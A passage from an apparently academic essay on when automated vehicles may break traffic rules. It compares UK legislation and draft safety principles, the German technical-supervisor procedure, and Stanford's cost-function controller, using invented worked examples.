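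Parliament then passed the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. To be authorised, a vehicle must be able to travel autonomously, safely and legally, and it travels legally if it travels "with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction". The Act therefore does not require perfect obedience. But the test is how likely infractions are, and it does not distinguish between a vehicle that mounts the kerb for an ambulance and one that does so because of a faulty sensor. If an exception such as section 34(4) applies, there may be no infraction, although that exception was written with a human defendant in mind.

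The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* also requires the transport secretary to prepare a Statement of Safety Principles. The principles must be designed to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make the roads safer than they would be without such vehicles. The secretary must consult businesses, road users and road safety groups, and the statement takes effect only if both Houses of Parliament approve it.

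The Department for Transport published a draft with ten principles in June 2026. Four of them bear on the ambulance:

- Principle 1: vehicles should follow traffic laws and the Highway Code, with no stated exception.
- Principle 3: they should take "contextually appropriate action to avoid or minimise harm".
- Principle 6: they should seek to minimise risk to their occupants and other road users.
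- Principle 8: they should interact safely with emergency services, which includes responding to their instructions.

A developer could cite Principles 3 and 6 in favour of mounting the kerb and Principle 1 against it, and the draft does not rank them. Principle 8 would also support mounting the kerb if a siren counts as an instruction, which is uncertain. Principle 1 is stricter than the Act, whose test for whether a vehicle travels legally allows an "acceptably low risk" of breaking traffic law. The transport secretary will use the principles to judge whether a vehicle is safe, and Principle 1 brings obedience to traffic law into that separate test without the same margin. Still, the secretary need only have "particular regard" to the principles, so a justified breach would not automatically count against authorisation.

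Principle 10 may push developers further towards obedience. When they compare a vehicle with human drivers or use data from them, those drivers should be unimpaired and undistracted, and should "follow traffic rules". This sensibly excludes the typical driver who speeds. But developers who take it literally may also discard recordings of careful drivers mounting the kerb for an ambulance, which are the best evidence of how careful drivers do it.

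The draft omits explainability as a principle because the Department prefers to deal with it elsewhere in the regulatory framework. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence had objected that people need to know why a vehicle acted as it did if they are to trust it. Other parts of the framework will therefore determine whether a British regulator can check why a vehicle broke a rule, as Santoni de Sio's word "demonstrably" requires.

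The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, an article by the law firm CMS. The next step is to put a draft before Parliament, and the Department for Transport expects the full framework to be in place in the second half of 2027.

### A formula set by legislators

Reed and colleagues, who studied the consultation responses on pavements and speeding, concluded that more detailed rules would not solve the problem. They proposed that public authorities give vehicles an ethical goal function, a formula that scores how good or bad a vehicle's behaviour is. The vehicle would estimate the score of each available manoeuvre and choose the best one, even if it broke a traffic rule.

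The function would be part of a hybrid system. Neural networks trained on examples would recognise objects and handle routine control, such as staying in lane. They would be supervised by a layer of explicit instructions written by people, which needs a mathematical definition of good and bad behaviour. Reed and colleagues think a machine cannot learn that definition from examples, so people have to write it. For a choice of speed, the inputs might include the risk of a collision, the condition of the road and the vehicle, the weather, and what other road users are doing. A similar calculation would determine whether and how to mount the pavement.

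Setting the function would be a political task. Reed and colleagues suggest that an international body, such as the United Nations forum on road traffic safety, agree on a common framework. Researchers would test candidate functions in simulation and the public would have a say before each country chose its own values. In Britain, the transport secretary would answer to voters for those values. Once the function was in use, officials would compare vehicles' behaviour with what the community accepts and adjust the values. Developers would then send the new version to their vehicles. A car crossing a border would switch to the other country's function.

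Manufacturers could still make one car feel sportier or more comfortable than another, but neither they nor the owner could change the function. Reed and colleagues reject an earlier proposal by Contissa and others for an "ethical knob", which would let a passenger set the car to favour other people, treat everyone equally or favour those inside. With such a knob, a pedestrian might die because a passenger had chosen the selfish setting. Developers would also still have to make ethical decisions, because they would have to decide what each setting did.

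Many respondents to the British consultation also wanted these decisions to be public. The Faculty of Advocates, which represents Scottish barristers, asked whether buyers should choose a car's ethics "alongside the paint colour and interior trim". Fox reported informal conversations with a carmaker known for its assertive brand, which was interested in having its vehicles behave assertively towards other road users. The National Franchised Dealers Association disagreed and expected competition between manufacturers to improve the ethics of their systems.

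### The ambulance in numbers

Reed and colleagues give no worked example, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose legislators assign 1,000 points of harm to a death and 100 to a serious injury. A vehicle is blocking an ambulance. If the vehicle stays on the road until the road widens, the ambulance will lose 30 seconds. In one ambulance call in 50, each minute of delay lowers the patient's chance of survival by 10 percentage points. In the other calls, the delay makes no difference.

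The expected harm of staying put is the chance that the call is urgent, times the delay in minutes, times the loss of survival per minute, times the points for a death:

0.02 × 0.5 × 0.10 × 1,000 = 1.0 point

If the vehicle mounts the kerb, the danger is that it strikes someone its sensors have missed. Suppose that the chance of this is 1 in 1,000 and that the result would be a serious injury:

0.001 × 100 = 0.1 points

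Mounting the kerb carries a tenth of the expected harm, so the vehicle does it. Each of the other rows below changes only one number.

| What changes | Staying put | Mounting the kerb | Less expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 | 0.1 | Mounting |
| The ambulance would lose only 2 seconds | 0.07 | 0.1 | Staying |
| A parked van hides a doorway, and the chance of striking someone rises to 1 in 50 | 1.0 | 2.0 | Staying |
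| Legislators multiply harm to people on the pavement by 15 | 1.0 | 1.5 | Staying |

In the second and third rows, the vehicle does what reason-tracking requires. It stays on the road when the ambulance has little to gain or when somebody may be behind the van, as a responsible driver probably would. An assessor can check this by changing the inputs one at a time and can read the weights directly, which is an important advantage over a neural network that makes the whole decision itself. In the last row, the street is unchanged, and the vehicle behaves differently only because legislators have given pedestrians' safety more weight.

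### Agreeing on the weights

Someone has to choose between the first row and the last. One reason for the higher weight is that people on the pavement have accepted no part in the emergency and are entitled to expect no vehicles there, but the patient in the ambulance is just as vulnerable and has no say either. Reed and colleagues report that everyone in the audience at a 2021 conference agreed, in an online poll, that safety should come before comfort or travel time. Agreeing on how to trade one person's safety against another's is much harder, and respondents to the British consultation disagreed even about whether a vehicle should ever leave the road.

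Parliament does settle disputes of this kind, for example when it sets speed limits, and Reed and colleagues accept that a function may be legitimate without everyone agreeing with it. But the way people think about driving may not yield weights for such a function. Csuvar, Houghton and colleagues, including Nick Reed, lead author of the 2021 proposal, carried out deliberative research for the Department for Transport on what "careful and competent" means. According to the Department, participants in the six workshops tended to describe good driving through behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, and much less through statistics or outcomes. Those descriptions are useful for writing principles like those in the draft statement, but somebody would still have to turn the behaviours into numbers.

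### Estimating rare events

The calculation also depends on accurate estimates. In the first row, mounting the kerb is the better choice as long as the chance of striking someone is below 1 in 100. After *n* attempts without an accident, one can be about 95% confident that the chance of an accident is below 3 divided by *n*. Showing that the chance is below 1 in 100 would therefore take about 300 kerb manoeuvres without striking anyone, and supporting the figure of 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000. All of them would have to take place in similar conditions, and each would put pedestrians at some risk.

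Reed and colleagues suggest simulating rare events, but admit that some assumptions would be uncertain. A simulation can include thousands of ambulances, but its designers have to decide how often a child runs out of a doorway, and that figure may be uncertain. A related problem is part of the reason the Department for Transport rejected a numerical safety target for vehicles. Early British deployments will be too small to give statistically significant results.

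### Always on, or only in emergencies?

Reed and colleagues discuss whether the function should run all the time or only in exceptional situations. The second option resembles section 34(4), under which the ban on pavement driving holds until there is an emergency. They see a serious problem with this option, because someone would have to define in advance which situations switch the function on, and these are by nature unexpected. A siren would be easy to specify as a trigger, but the person defining the triggers might not think of a mattress falling off a lorry.

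A function that is always on needs no trigger, but it recalculates at every moment whether to follow each traffic rule, which responsible drivers do not do. It might calculate a tiny expected benefit from putting two wheels on the pavement to give an oncoming van more room, and the vehicle might then do this on every narrow street. Each manoeuvre might be harmless, but together they would make the pavement a place where people have to watch for cars. The function could include a penalty for this loss of security, but legislators would have to think of it first, and a calculation about one vehicle on one street is likely to leave it out.

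### Does a responsible driver keep score?

The driver in the ambulance case takes the siren as a sign that somebody better informed has judged the journey urgent, and makes way if she can do so without endangering anyone. She almost certainly does not estimate the patient's chance of survival. She treats an empty pavement as close to a precondition for mounting it. If a woman with a pushchair were standing there, the driver would wait for her to move or look for another place to pull over, rather than weigh the patient's expected benefit against the woman's expected injury.

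Reed and colleagues would answer that their function can score more than outcomes. It belongs to a framework called augmented utilitarianism, in which a formula can also score features of the agent, the action and the people observing it, over the whole course of an event. Legislators could therefore give a heavy penalty to driving towards a pedestrian on the pavement, whether or not anyone comes to harm. With enough terms of this kind, the vehicle would wait for the woman with the pushchair too. But the framework is flexible enough to accommodate bad reasoning as well as good, so whether a vehicle tracks a responsible driver's reasons depends on which terms legislators include.

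The goal function can only include the considerations its designers have thought of, and they will leave some out. Suppose the ambulance has arrived, and a paramedic waves the car on because the crew needs the space in front. A human driver understands and moves forward along the road. If the function has no term for the gesture, the vehicle will continue to treat the siren as a reason to clear the way, and may climb onto the pavement that the crew is about to use for the stretcher. Reed Mobility (2023), in a follow-up to the proposal, notes that human drivers combine explicit instruction with a wide range of learned and evolved social skills. The goal function is meant to make up for some of the skills a machine lacks.

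## Germany: the vehicle asks a human for permission

A person watching through the vehicle's cameras would probably have understood the paramedic's wave. German law requires such a person to be available. If a driverless vehicle can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must stop and propose a manoeuvre to a human, who decides whether it may go ahead. This is a version of the second option in Recommendation 4 by Bonnefon and colleagues, which is to let a human decide.

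The procedure dates from 2021, when parliament added sections 1d to 1l to the Road Traffic Act. In *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022) call these sections the first national framework for "level four" vehicles, which need no driver within a defined area. The justice ministry (Bundesministerium der Justiz) publishes the current text of the Act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), which includes amendments of May 2026.

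### The procedure step by step

A driverless vehicle may operate only in an area that the authorities have approved for it. There it must follow the traffic rules by itself, without anyone watching it constantly. If it can go on only by breaking traffic law, section 1e requires it to be capable of the first two steps below, and section 1f governs the third:

1. The vehicle enters a "minimal-risk condition", which means that it stops in the safest place it can and switches on its hazard lights.
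2. It proposes possible manoeuvres to a person called the technical supervisor and sends data for judging the situation.
3. The supervisor evaluates the proposal and must release it if the data allow a judgement and the manoeuvre would not endanger road safety.
4. The vehicle carries out the manoeuvre itself, unless this would endanger people.

The supervisor may also specify a different manoeuvre. The vehicle must check whether that manoeuvre would endanger anyone and, if so, reject it and return to the minimal-risk condition. It must also stop if it loses its radio link to the supervisor. The Act does not list the data the vehicle must send, so a manufacturer could presumably choose live video, a map of detected objects or both.

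The supervisor must be an individual, not a company. The government explained in the bill, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), that a firm's internal organisation should not interfere with the supervisor's duties. This fits the idea of meaningful human control. According to the Library of Congress (2021), the vehicle's registered keeper must take out additional liability insurance for the supervisor.

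The Bundesministerium der Justiz's ordinance *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022) sets the supervisor's qualifications. A supervisor must have a degree or technician's certificate in a field such as vehicle or electrical engineering, training from the manufacturer, a driving licence for that class of vehicle and no more than three penalty points. Supervisors may delegate to assistants with at least three years' experience in the motor or transport sector. These requirements select people who understand the machine, and only the licence and the limit on points are evidence that they drive well.

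### A broken-down lorry beside a solid line

The government's own example in the bill is an obstacle blocking one lane of a two-lane road with a solid line down the middle. Human drivers pass it one after another, each first making sure nothing is coming the other way and looking out for other road users. The government did not expect automated vehicles to be able to handle all such situations at first.

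Suppose a broken-down lorry is blocking a driverless shuttle bus. The shuttle stops, switches on its hazard lights and calculates that it can get past only by crossing the line. It sends the supervisor its camera images and a proposed path around the lorry. She sees that the lorry's driver has put out a warning triangle, that the road ahead is straight and that the oncoming lane is empty, so she releases the manoeuvre. As the shuttle is about to pull out, a motorcycle appears in the oncoming lane. The shuttle waits for it to pass, checks again and then drives around the lorry.

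Under the ordinance, the driving system still decides, based on the traffic at that moment, whether a manoeuvre the supervisor has approved is safe to carry out. The shuttle therefore needs the supervisor's permission to cross the line, but its driving system chooses when to cross. A human driver makes both decisions, and choosing when to cross takes skill.

It is unclear whether the supervisor's release makes the crossing lawful. Sections 1d to 1f do not address this, and in the bill the government referred only to "supposedly" (*vermeintlich*) breaking traffic rules in such cases. If the crossing is still an offence, the supervisor may have to rely on the same official tolerance as the drivers who passed the lorry before the shuttle arrived.

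The procedure is also limited to situations where the vehicle cannot continue lawfully, as in the lorry example. A vehicle behind a slow cyclist can continue lawfully at the cyclist's speed, so it has no duty to stop and ask. It would presumably stay behind the bicycle, even if passing would be safer for the cyclist. A second provision lets a supervisor help when the driving system cannot handle some other difficulty, but the system can easily follow a bicycle.

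The procedure mostly doesn't cover the ambulance case either. The ordinance requires driverless vehicles to recognise emergency vehicles and respond with suitable manoeuvres, and it lets driverless vehicles leave their lane to make way. It does not specify whether a suitable manoeuvre may include mounting the pavement.

In the bill, the government proposed leaving places out of the approved area if a system cannot follow the traffic rules there. It gave level crossings without barriers as a possible example.

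### How this fits with European and United Nations rules

A manufacturer can now use an approval under the 2022 EU regulation instead of a German approval. The vehicle still needs a supervisor, because it must meet all the conditions in section 1e of the Road Traffic Act before it may operate in Germany. These include being able to stop, propose a manoeuvre and refuse a dangerous instruction.

The EU and United Nations regulations both require vehicles to comply with traffic rules. A vehicle that must follow national rules can also use the exceptions in national law, such as the French one for passing cyclists. But the duty to comply does not by itself allow a vehicle to break a rule on the grounds that doing so would be safer. A manufacturer might defend a justified breach by citing the United Nations standard of a competent human driver, but relying on that argument would be risky.

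The EU regulation's duty to record intentional lane crossings also does not settle whether a vehicle may cross a solid line, because many such crossings are ordinary, lawful lane changes. The German procedure is more specific because it sets out who decides and what test she must apply.

### When there is no time to ask

A vehicle travelling at 50 km/h covers 50,000 metres in 3,600 seconds, or about 13.9 metres per second. The distance it covers while waiting for an answer is therefore:

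- in two seconds: 2 × 13.9 = 28 metres;
- in ten seconds: 10 × 13.9 = 139 metres.

A supervisor has to notice the request, look at the images, understand an unfamiliar street and decide. A supervisor who did all this in ten seconds would be quick, and in two seconds would barely have time to find the right screen.

Bonnefon and colleagues cite a simulator study in which the automation suddenly failed just before a curve. Participants had two seconds to react, and none kept the car on the road. In other simulator studies, professional lorry drivers travelling in a close convoy coped well when they were asked in good time to take over and the situation was not critical. Participants in these studies had to take over the steering, which is harder in some ways than approving a manoeuvre. But they were already in the vehicle, while a remote supervisor may have been dealing with another street.

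German law deals with this by making the vehicle stop first, which works if there is room to stop. The braking distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration. The ordinance uses a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared for most driverless vehicles in one of its collision tests, and 2.4 for those carrying standing or unbelted passengers. From 50 km/h, once the brakes are fully on, the distances are:

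- belted passengers: 13.9² ÷ (2 × 6) = 16 metres;
- standing passengers: 13.9² ÷ (2 × 2.4) = 40 metres.

Suppose a mattress falls off a lorry and lands 25 metres ahead. A car with belted passengers can stop in time and, if the mattress blocks its lane, ask for permission to go round it. A shuttle with standing passengers would have to swerve or brake harder than 2.4 m/s², which could throw them to the floor. It would reach the mattress in less than two seconds, too soon for a supervisor to help.

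In such an emergency, the vehicle decides alone. The ordinance requires it to avoid collisions by braking, or by swerving in a way that endangers nobody else, and lets it leave its lane to do so. It does not state whether the vehicle may cross a solid line when it swerves. German law therefore cannot rely on a human's judgement in cases like Willer's, where a court is most likely to accept necessity as a defence. Santoni de Sio's same-reasoning condition applies fully to these cases.

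After the release, the shuttle still needs time to get past the broken-down lorry. If this takes ten seconds, an oncoming car at 50 km/h will cover 139 metres meanwhile, so the road must be clear for at least that far beyond the point where the shuttle returns to its lane. A supervisor who looked at the road ten seconds earlier cannot guarantee this, which is a good reason to leave the final check to the vehicle.

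### Several vehicles, one supervisor

The *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025) distinguishes remote driving, in which a person steers and brakes from a distance, from remote assistance, in which the person gives guidance and the vehicle drives itself. The German procedure is a form of remote assistance. A slow answer is less dangerous here than in remote driving because the vehicle is usually standing still. But a stationary shuttle can block other traffic, and a supervisor with a queue of requests may be tempted to hurry.

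The bill allowed one supervisor to look after several vehicles if she could still carry out her duties for each, and the government set no maximum. Fleet operators have a financial reason to assign each supervisor many vehicles. An expert interviewed for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) said that remote operation pays only if remote operators spend their waiting time on other tasks, such as monitoring the fleet. *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a position paper from the German digital industry association Bitkom, calls for technical supervision that is workable as fleets grow.

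A calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly a supervisor can become overloaded. Suppose each vehicle makes a request every two hours and each request takes two minutes to handle. With 20 vehicles, the supervisor receives 10 requests an hour and is busy for 20 minutes an hour. If requests arrive at random, about a third of them come while she is handling another. With 50 vehicles, she is busy for 50 minutes an hour, and about five in six requests have to wait.

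Experimental evidence supports this. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) compared several ways for remote operators to guide vehicles past road works, with different numbers of simultaneous requests. As the number of vehicles rose, operators became less able to attend to requests in time. With four requests, vehicles went unattended for longest on average, and operators differed most from one another. Operators neglected vehicles less overall when they used a method called path planning than when they set a trajectory.

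These results suggest that regulators should limit the number of vehicles per supervisor, perhaps according to the controls she uses and her own test results. But missed requests and waiting times mainly measure attention. They do not measure how often a supervisor would approve a manoeuvre that a careful driver would refuse, which is the more important error here.

### Judgement or signature?

The government's first draft came close to making the supervisor's approval a formality. She had to release a manoeuvre as soon as the vehicle displayed it and the data allowed her to assess it. The draft had no rule for an unfavourable assessment. The Bundestag's transport committee changed this in its report, the *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Verkehr und digitale Infrastruktur* (2021). The supervisor now has to evaluate the manoeuvre, and her duty to release it applies only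 if it does not endanger road safety.

The supervisor does exercise judgement, but on a narrower question than a driver does. A driver stuck behind the lorry also considers whether she needs to cross the line at all, and may wait a minute if the lorry's driver is climbing back into his cab. In the German procedure, the vehicle first assesses whether there is a lawful way to continue, and the supervisor mainly assesses how dangerous the proposed way round is. She can still take the returning driver into account if she interprets her task broadly, but the Act does not require her to.

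The vehicle also influences her decision by choosing what to propose and what to show her. She cannot lean forward to see past the lorry or hear a motorcycle approaching, and if the cameras miss a cyclist, she may too. After several hundred sensible proposals, she may stop examining them closely. A high approval rate would not prove that she had stopped, because the proposals may have been good.

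A better test would be to mix simulated bad proposals into her training exercises and count how many she refuses. In one, a motorcycle might be half hidden behind a hedge, and in another, the lorry might already be moving off. The ordinance already requires annual training for supervisors' assistants, ending with a practical exam that includes simulated malfunctions, so an examiner could add such proposals without much difficulty. An assessor could check a vehicle for reason-tracking in the same way.

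The records required by law are less useful for this purpose. Under section 1g of the Road Traffic Act, the keeper must store the number and times of released manoeuvres, the vehicle's position and speed, and any commands sent to it. The section does not require the keeper to store the supervisor's reasons. The ordinance does require her to investigate why the vehicle stopped and whether it needed to, and to document the result before she lets it continue. That document explains the stop, but it need not explain why crossing the line was justified. The licensing authority can obtain the supervisor's name, so someone could ask her, although she may not remember the lorry after handling hundreds of requests.

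## Crossing a double line to pass a parked vehicle: the Stanford controller

In Germany, a supervisor decides whether a driverless shuttle may cross a solid line to get round a broken-down lorry. Engineers at Stanford University designed a controller that leaves a very similar decision to the vehicle. In their scenario, an obstacle such as a parked delivery van blocks a car's lane on a two-lane road with a double yellow line down the middle, which American drivers may not normally cross. *Incorporating Ethical Considerations Into Automated Vehicle Control* (Thornton, Pan and colleagues, 2017) turns this scenario into a calculation for the car's control system.

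Two members of the group, Gerdes and Thornton, had already explained the idea for general readers and simulated it in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016). They argue that engineers can translate much of moral philosophy surprisingly directly into the mathematics of steering and braking.

### Planning a few seconds ahead

The controller uses model predictive control, a method that chooses each steering command by predicting where it would lead. It repeats four steps:

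1. It measures the car's position, heading and speed.
2. Using a mathematical model of the car, it predicts the paths that different series of steering commands would produce over the next few seconds.
3. It scores the paths and picks the one with the lowest score, or "cost".
4. It carries out only the first steering command of that path, then starts again from the car's new position.

Yusha'u (2022), in *Agent-Based Ethical Decision-Making Control Optimization Framework for Self-driving Vehicles*, simulated a similar design that repeats these steps 100 times a second, so at 50 km/h the car moves only about 14 centimetres between plans. Throwing away the rest of each plan lets the controller correct for the model's errors, but a poor model can still make the car steer badly. Yusha'u's model at first left out a steering delay of about 40 milliseconds, and the simulated car swayed as the controller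 corrected itself. Adding the delay roughly halved the error in the predicted steering-wheel angle.

A controller cannot choose which side of the van to pass on by making small corrections to its path, because a path halfway between the two sides runs into the back of the van. Yusha'u's controller therefore marks out and compares three separate corridors, one to the left of the van, one to the right over the shoulder, and one that ends in a stop behind it.

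The score comes from a cost function. The simplest one that Gerdes and Thornton give for steering has two terms:

J = C₁ Σ e(i)² + C₂ Σ |δ(j+1) − δ(j)|

- J is the total cost of a path.
- e(i) is the distance between the car and its intended path, here the middle of its lane, at moment i. Squaring it makes a deviation of two metres count four times as much as a deviation of one metre.
- δ(j) is the steering angle at moment j, so the second sum adds up how much the steering changes from each moment to the next.
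- C₁ and C₂ are weights, which the engineers choose. A higher C₂ gives gentler steering and lets the car stray further from the middle of the lane.

### A limit or a price

An engineer can add the double yellow line to this program as a hard constraint or as a penalty. With a hard constraint, the program rejects every path that crosses the line, whatever its advantages. With a penalty, the program can still choose a path that crosses the line if the path's other advantages outweigh the penalty.

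Gerdes and Thornton make avoiding collisions a constraint rather than a cost with a very large weight. They argue that when one cost is thousands or millions of times larger than another, the calculation becomes unstable and can produce jerky or extreme steering. They also think that a weight would misstate the priority, because a car should avoid hitting a pedestrian however sharply it has to steer.

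But the more constraints a program has, the more likely it is that no path satisfies them all, and the car must still choose one. The usual solution is a soft constraint, which the program obeys as long as some path satisfies every constraint. When none does, the program replaces the soft constraint with a very large penalty for violating it. Engineers can make some penalties larger than others to decide which constraint the car violates first. Gerdes and Thornton suggest protecting pedestrians and cyclists first, then other vehicles, then objects.

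This order requires the car to recognise what kind of thing is in front of it, but not to predict injuries. Goodall's *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2014) had sketched a more ambitious formula, which scores each path by its expected harm. Gerdes and Thornton doubt that a car's sensors can supply the information this formula needs. They also repeat Goodall's example of a car that hits a helmeted motorcyclist rather than one without a helmet, because the helmeted rider is more likely to survive. Such cars would give people a reason not to wear helmets.

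In their simulations, a car on a two-lane road with a shoulder meets an obstacle in its lane. The result depended on how the program treated the edges of the lane:

| Treatment of the lane edges | What the simulated car did |
|---|---|
| Hard constraints, or very high costs, on both sides | Braked and stayed behind the obstacle |
| Low cost on the centre line, in a zone where passing is allowed | Passed on the left |
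| Other lane too hazardous, shoulder safe to use | Passed on the right, over the shoulder |

The road markings in that simulation allowed the car to pass on the left, so the simulation does not show a justified breach. Gerdes and Thornton warn that where passing is forbidden, the car may be unable to see far enough ahead, so it may be wrong to save time by lowering the penalty for crossing the line. Thornton (2018), *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, tested this harder case with a real vehicle on an obstructed two-lane road with a double yellow line. The experiments showed how the design choices affect the vehicle's driving.

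### Duties, outcomes and roles

The two ways of programming the double line correspond to two traditions in moral philosophy. A hard constraint resembles deontological ethics, which judges an act by whether it respects a duty, while a cost function resembles consequentialism, which judges an act by its results. Gerdes and Thornton conclude that neither is enough for a car, and recommend treating collision avoidance as a duty while weighing traffic rules against other goals.

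A third tradition, virtue ethics, asks what a person of good character would do, and Thornton uses it to guide the choice of weights. What counts as good driving can also depend on the vehicle's role. A driverless taxi might give more weight to its passengers' comfort, as a good chauffeur would. Gerdes and Thornton imagine a driverless ambulance keeping a wider distance from pedestrians, in the spirit of the doctor's oath to do no harm. Yusha'u modelled an emergency vehicle with a lower penalty for leaving the intended path, so that it could manoeuvre more freely. Both choices are plausible, but they could conflict on a crowded street, so the vehicle's role alone does not determine the weights.

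Gerdes and Thornton use human driving to justify treating traffic rules as costs. Drivers roll through stop signs, exceed the speed limit by a few miles per hour, and cross a double yellow line to pass a double-parked vehicle. In their view, these drivers treat a rule as one consideration among several, including the likelihood and price of a ticket. They add that other road users may not accept automated vehicles that hold up traffic by obeying every rule.

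This is good evidence about the typical driver, but a responsible driver's reasons may differ. Crossing the line to pass a double-parked van is easier to defend than a rolling stop, but a cost function can represent both the same way.

### The parked van in numbers

The following numbers are invented. Suppose the controller looks ahead 10 seconds and compares two paths. On the first, the car brakes and stands behind the van for the last 7 seconds. On the second, it crosses the double yellow line, passes the van and returns to its lane. At five moments along this second path, the car is 0, 2, 3, 2 and 0 metres from the middle of its lane. The squares of these distances add up to 0 + 4 + 9 + 4 + 0 = 17.

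When the car is in the middle of its lane, its left side is 1 metre from the line. At the five moments, that side is therefore 0, 1, 2, 1 and 0 metres over the line, which adds up to 4.

By Gerdes and Thornton's two terms alone, stopping would be the perfect choice, because a car that brakes in the middle of its lane never deviates and never turns the wheel. To make the car pass, an engineer has to put a price on standing still. To keep the sum short, this example leaves out the steering term and uses three weights:

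- 2 points for each square metre of deviation from the lane;
- 10 points for each second at a standstill;
- 5 points for each metre over the line.

| Path | Deviation | Standstill | Line | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop behind the van | 2 × 0 = 0 | 10 × 7 = 70 | 5 × 0 = 0 | 70 |
| Cross and pass | 2 × 17 = 34 | 10 × 0 = 0 | 5 × 4 = 20 | 54 |

Passing costs less, so the car crosses the line. If *w* is the weight on the line, passing costs 34 + 4*w*, and the decision changes where this equals the cost of stopping:

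34 + 4*w* = 70, so *w* = 9

The car passes the van if the weight is below 9 and stops if it is above 9. A hard constraint has the same effect as an infinite weight, so with one the car would wait behind the van for as long as the van stayed there.

If avoiding collisions is a hard constraint, the program rejects the passing path whenever it predicts a collision with an oncoming car, regardless of the weights on crossing the line and on delay. This matches a responsible driver's decision well, since she would wait as long as necessary to avoid a head-on crash.

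A weight between 9 and 16.5 makes the car stop behind the van and then cross the line. With a weight of 12, the penalty as the car approaches is 34 + 48 = 82 points for passing and 70 for stopping, so it stops. Once it has stopped, the penalty for waiting through the next 10 seconds is 100 points, while the penalty for passing is still about 82, so it crosses the line. The decision changes only because the car would now spend more of the next 10 seconds waiting. It has no new information about the road, although it appears to have stopped, looked and reconsidered, as a careful driver might.

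### What the weight on the line leaves out

An inspector can read the three weights, work out that the decision changes at 9, and check this on a test track. The car could also store the totals for every crossing, so that a court could see exactly what determined the decision. Santoni de Sio's same-reasoning condition includes the word "demonstrably", and this controller could meet that part of it about as well as one could expect of a machine.

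But in this example, the court would learn that the car crossed the line to save time. The European experts ruled out efficiency as a reason for breaking a traffic rule, so a programmer who followed them would leave time at a standstill out of the decision, and the car would stay behind the van. Gerdes and Thornton partially answer this by pointing out that a stopped car and a parked van together make a larger obstacle for everyone behind. If the reason to cross is the danger to following traffic, though, the program should measure that danger instead of counting seconds at a standstill, which gives the same 70 points on a busy road as on an empty one.

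A single weight also produces the same decision whenever the program's inputs are the same, even if the situations differ. Suppose the vehicle ahead is the last car in a queue at a red light. The distances and the waiting time are the same as before, so the totals are still 70 and 54, and the car crosses the double yellow line to overtake the queue. A human driver who saw the red light and the row of brake lights would not consider overtaking. To prevent the manoeuvre, an engineer has to add a way of telling a parked vehicle from a waiting one. Further additions are needed for a van whose driver is climbing back in and for a stopped school bus with children getting off.

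If a bend hides the oncoming lane, the program may predict no collision only because the sensors have detected no car. Engineers can raise the weight on the line wherever the view is poor, or make visibility part of the plan. Andersen, Alonso-Mora and colleagues (2020) took the second approach in *Trajectory Optimization and Situational Analysis Framework for Autonomous Overtaking With Visibility Maximization*, for a car that has to overtake an unexpected obstacle on a two-way street. They start from the idea that a human driver would first make sure the opposite lane is free and there is enough room. Planning for visibility means the car's behaviour tracks one more of a responsible driver's reasons.

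The weights also need a justification. Thornton told Canadian Underwriter, an insurance magazine, that philosophy lets engineers justify their programming "instead of arbitrarily choosing a value or decision". Philosophy can support penalizing the car for crossing the line, but it is hard to see how it could show that the line's weight should be 5 and not 12. An operator who wanted faster trips could double the weight on standstill to 20, and the car would cross whenever the line's weight was below 26.5. Reed and colleagues would have public authorities set such numbers, which would at least stop operators from choosing them for commercial reasons.

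Thornton's thesis uses a method called value sensitive design to connect the numbers to human values. Designers identify the values at stake, turn them into technical specifications, test the result and revise it. Thornton applied the method in two rounds to a different problem, a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The car adjusts its speed according to its estimate of whether a pedestrian will cross, and Thornton tested it on a closed course. The method gives an assessor a record of why the designers chose their numbers, although different designers could still choose different ones.

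*A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) leaves the planning program unchanged and separately evaluates whether the path it chooses fits the reasons of the people affected. Such an evaluation could flag a car that overtakes a queue at a red light, if somebody had listed the reasons against doing so.

### A stricter view of the law

Gerdes later took a much stricter line on traffic rules. With five co-authors, he set out a policy for the rare cases in which a vehicle cannot meet all its obligations at once. D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022), in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, call a situation exceptional if the care that a vehicle owes to a road user conflicts with the traffic code, or if its duties to several road users conflict with one another. They propose four principles:

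- **Principle 0:** the vehicle owes a strict duty of care to each road user, and may not breach its duty to one in order to resolve a conflict with another.
- **Principle 1:** it sets aside a traffic rule when this is necessary to avoid or lessen an imminent collision, no lawful manoeuvre would avoid the collision, obeying would lead to greater harm, and the breach violates no duty to anyone else.
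- **Principle 2A:** in all other cases, it obeys every traffic rule that is explicit.
- **Principle 2B:** where a rule calls for judgement, it chooses manoeuvres that help traffic to move, as long as the risk is reasonable.

Avoiding a collision therefore comes before obeying the traffic code, and the code comes before mobility. A long enough delay could outweigh the rule against crossing the double line in the 2016 design, but it never can under Principle 2A. Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* states that an automated vehicle should break the law only when necessary to avoid a collision. On this view, a car that crosses an empty oncoming lane to avoid hitting a bicycle may violate the traffic code, but it does not break the law as a whole.

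The argument for this position is that driving rests on a social contract, made up of the traffic code and the court decisions and legal principles around it. D'Amato and colleagues think this body of law already contains society's answers to most ethical questions about driving. They rely heavily on the necessity defence, and quote a Californian judge who wrote that nobody need "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code". They also cite *Leming v. Texas*, a ruling that a driver may leave the lane to some degree, if it is prudent, to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed from the bicycle lane. Other courts read the code literally. One in Florida held that parking more than twelve inches from the kerb was enough to justify a police stop.

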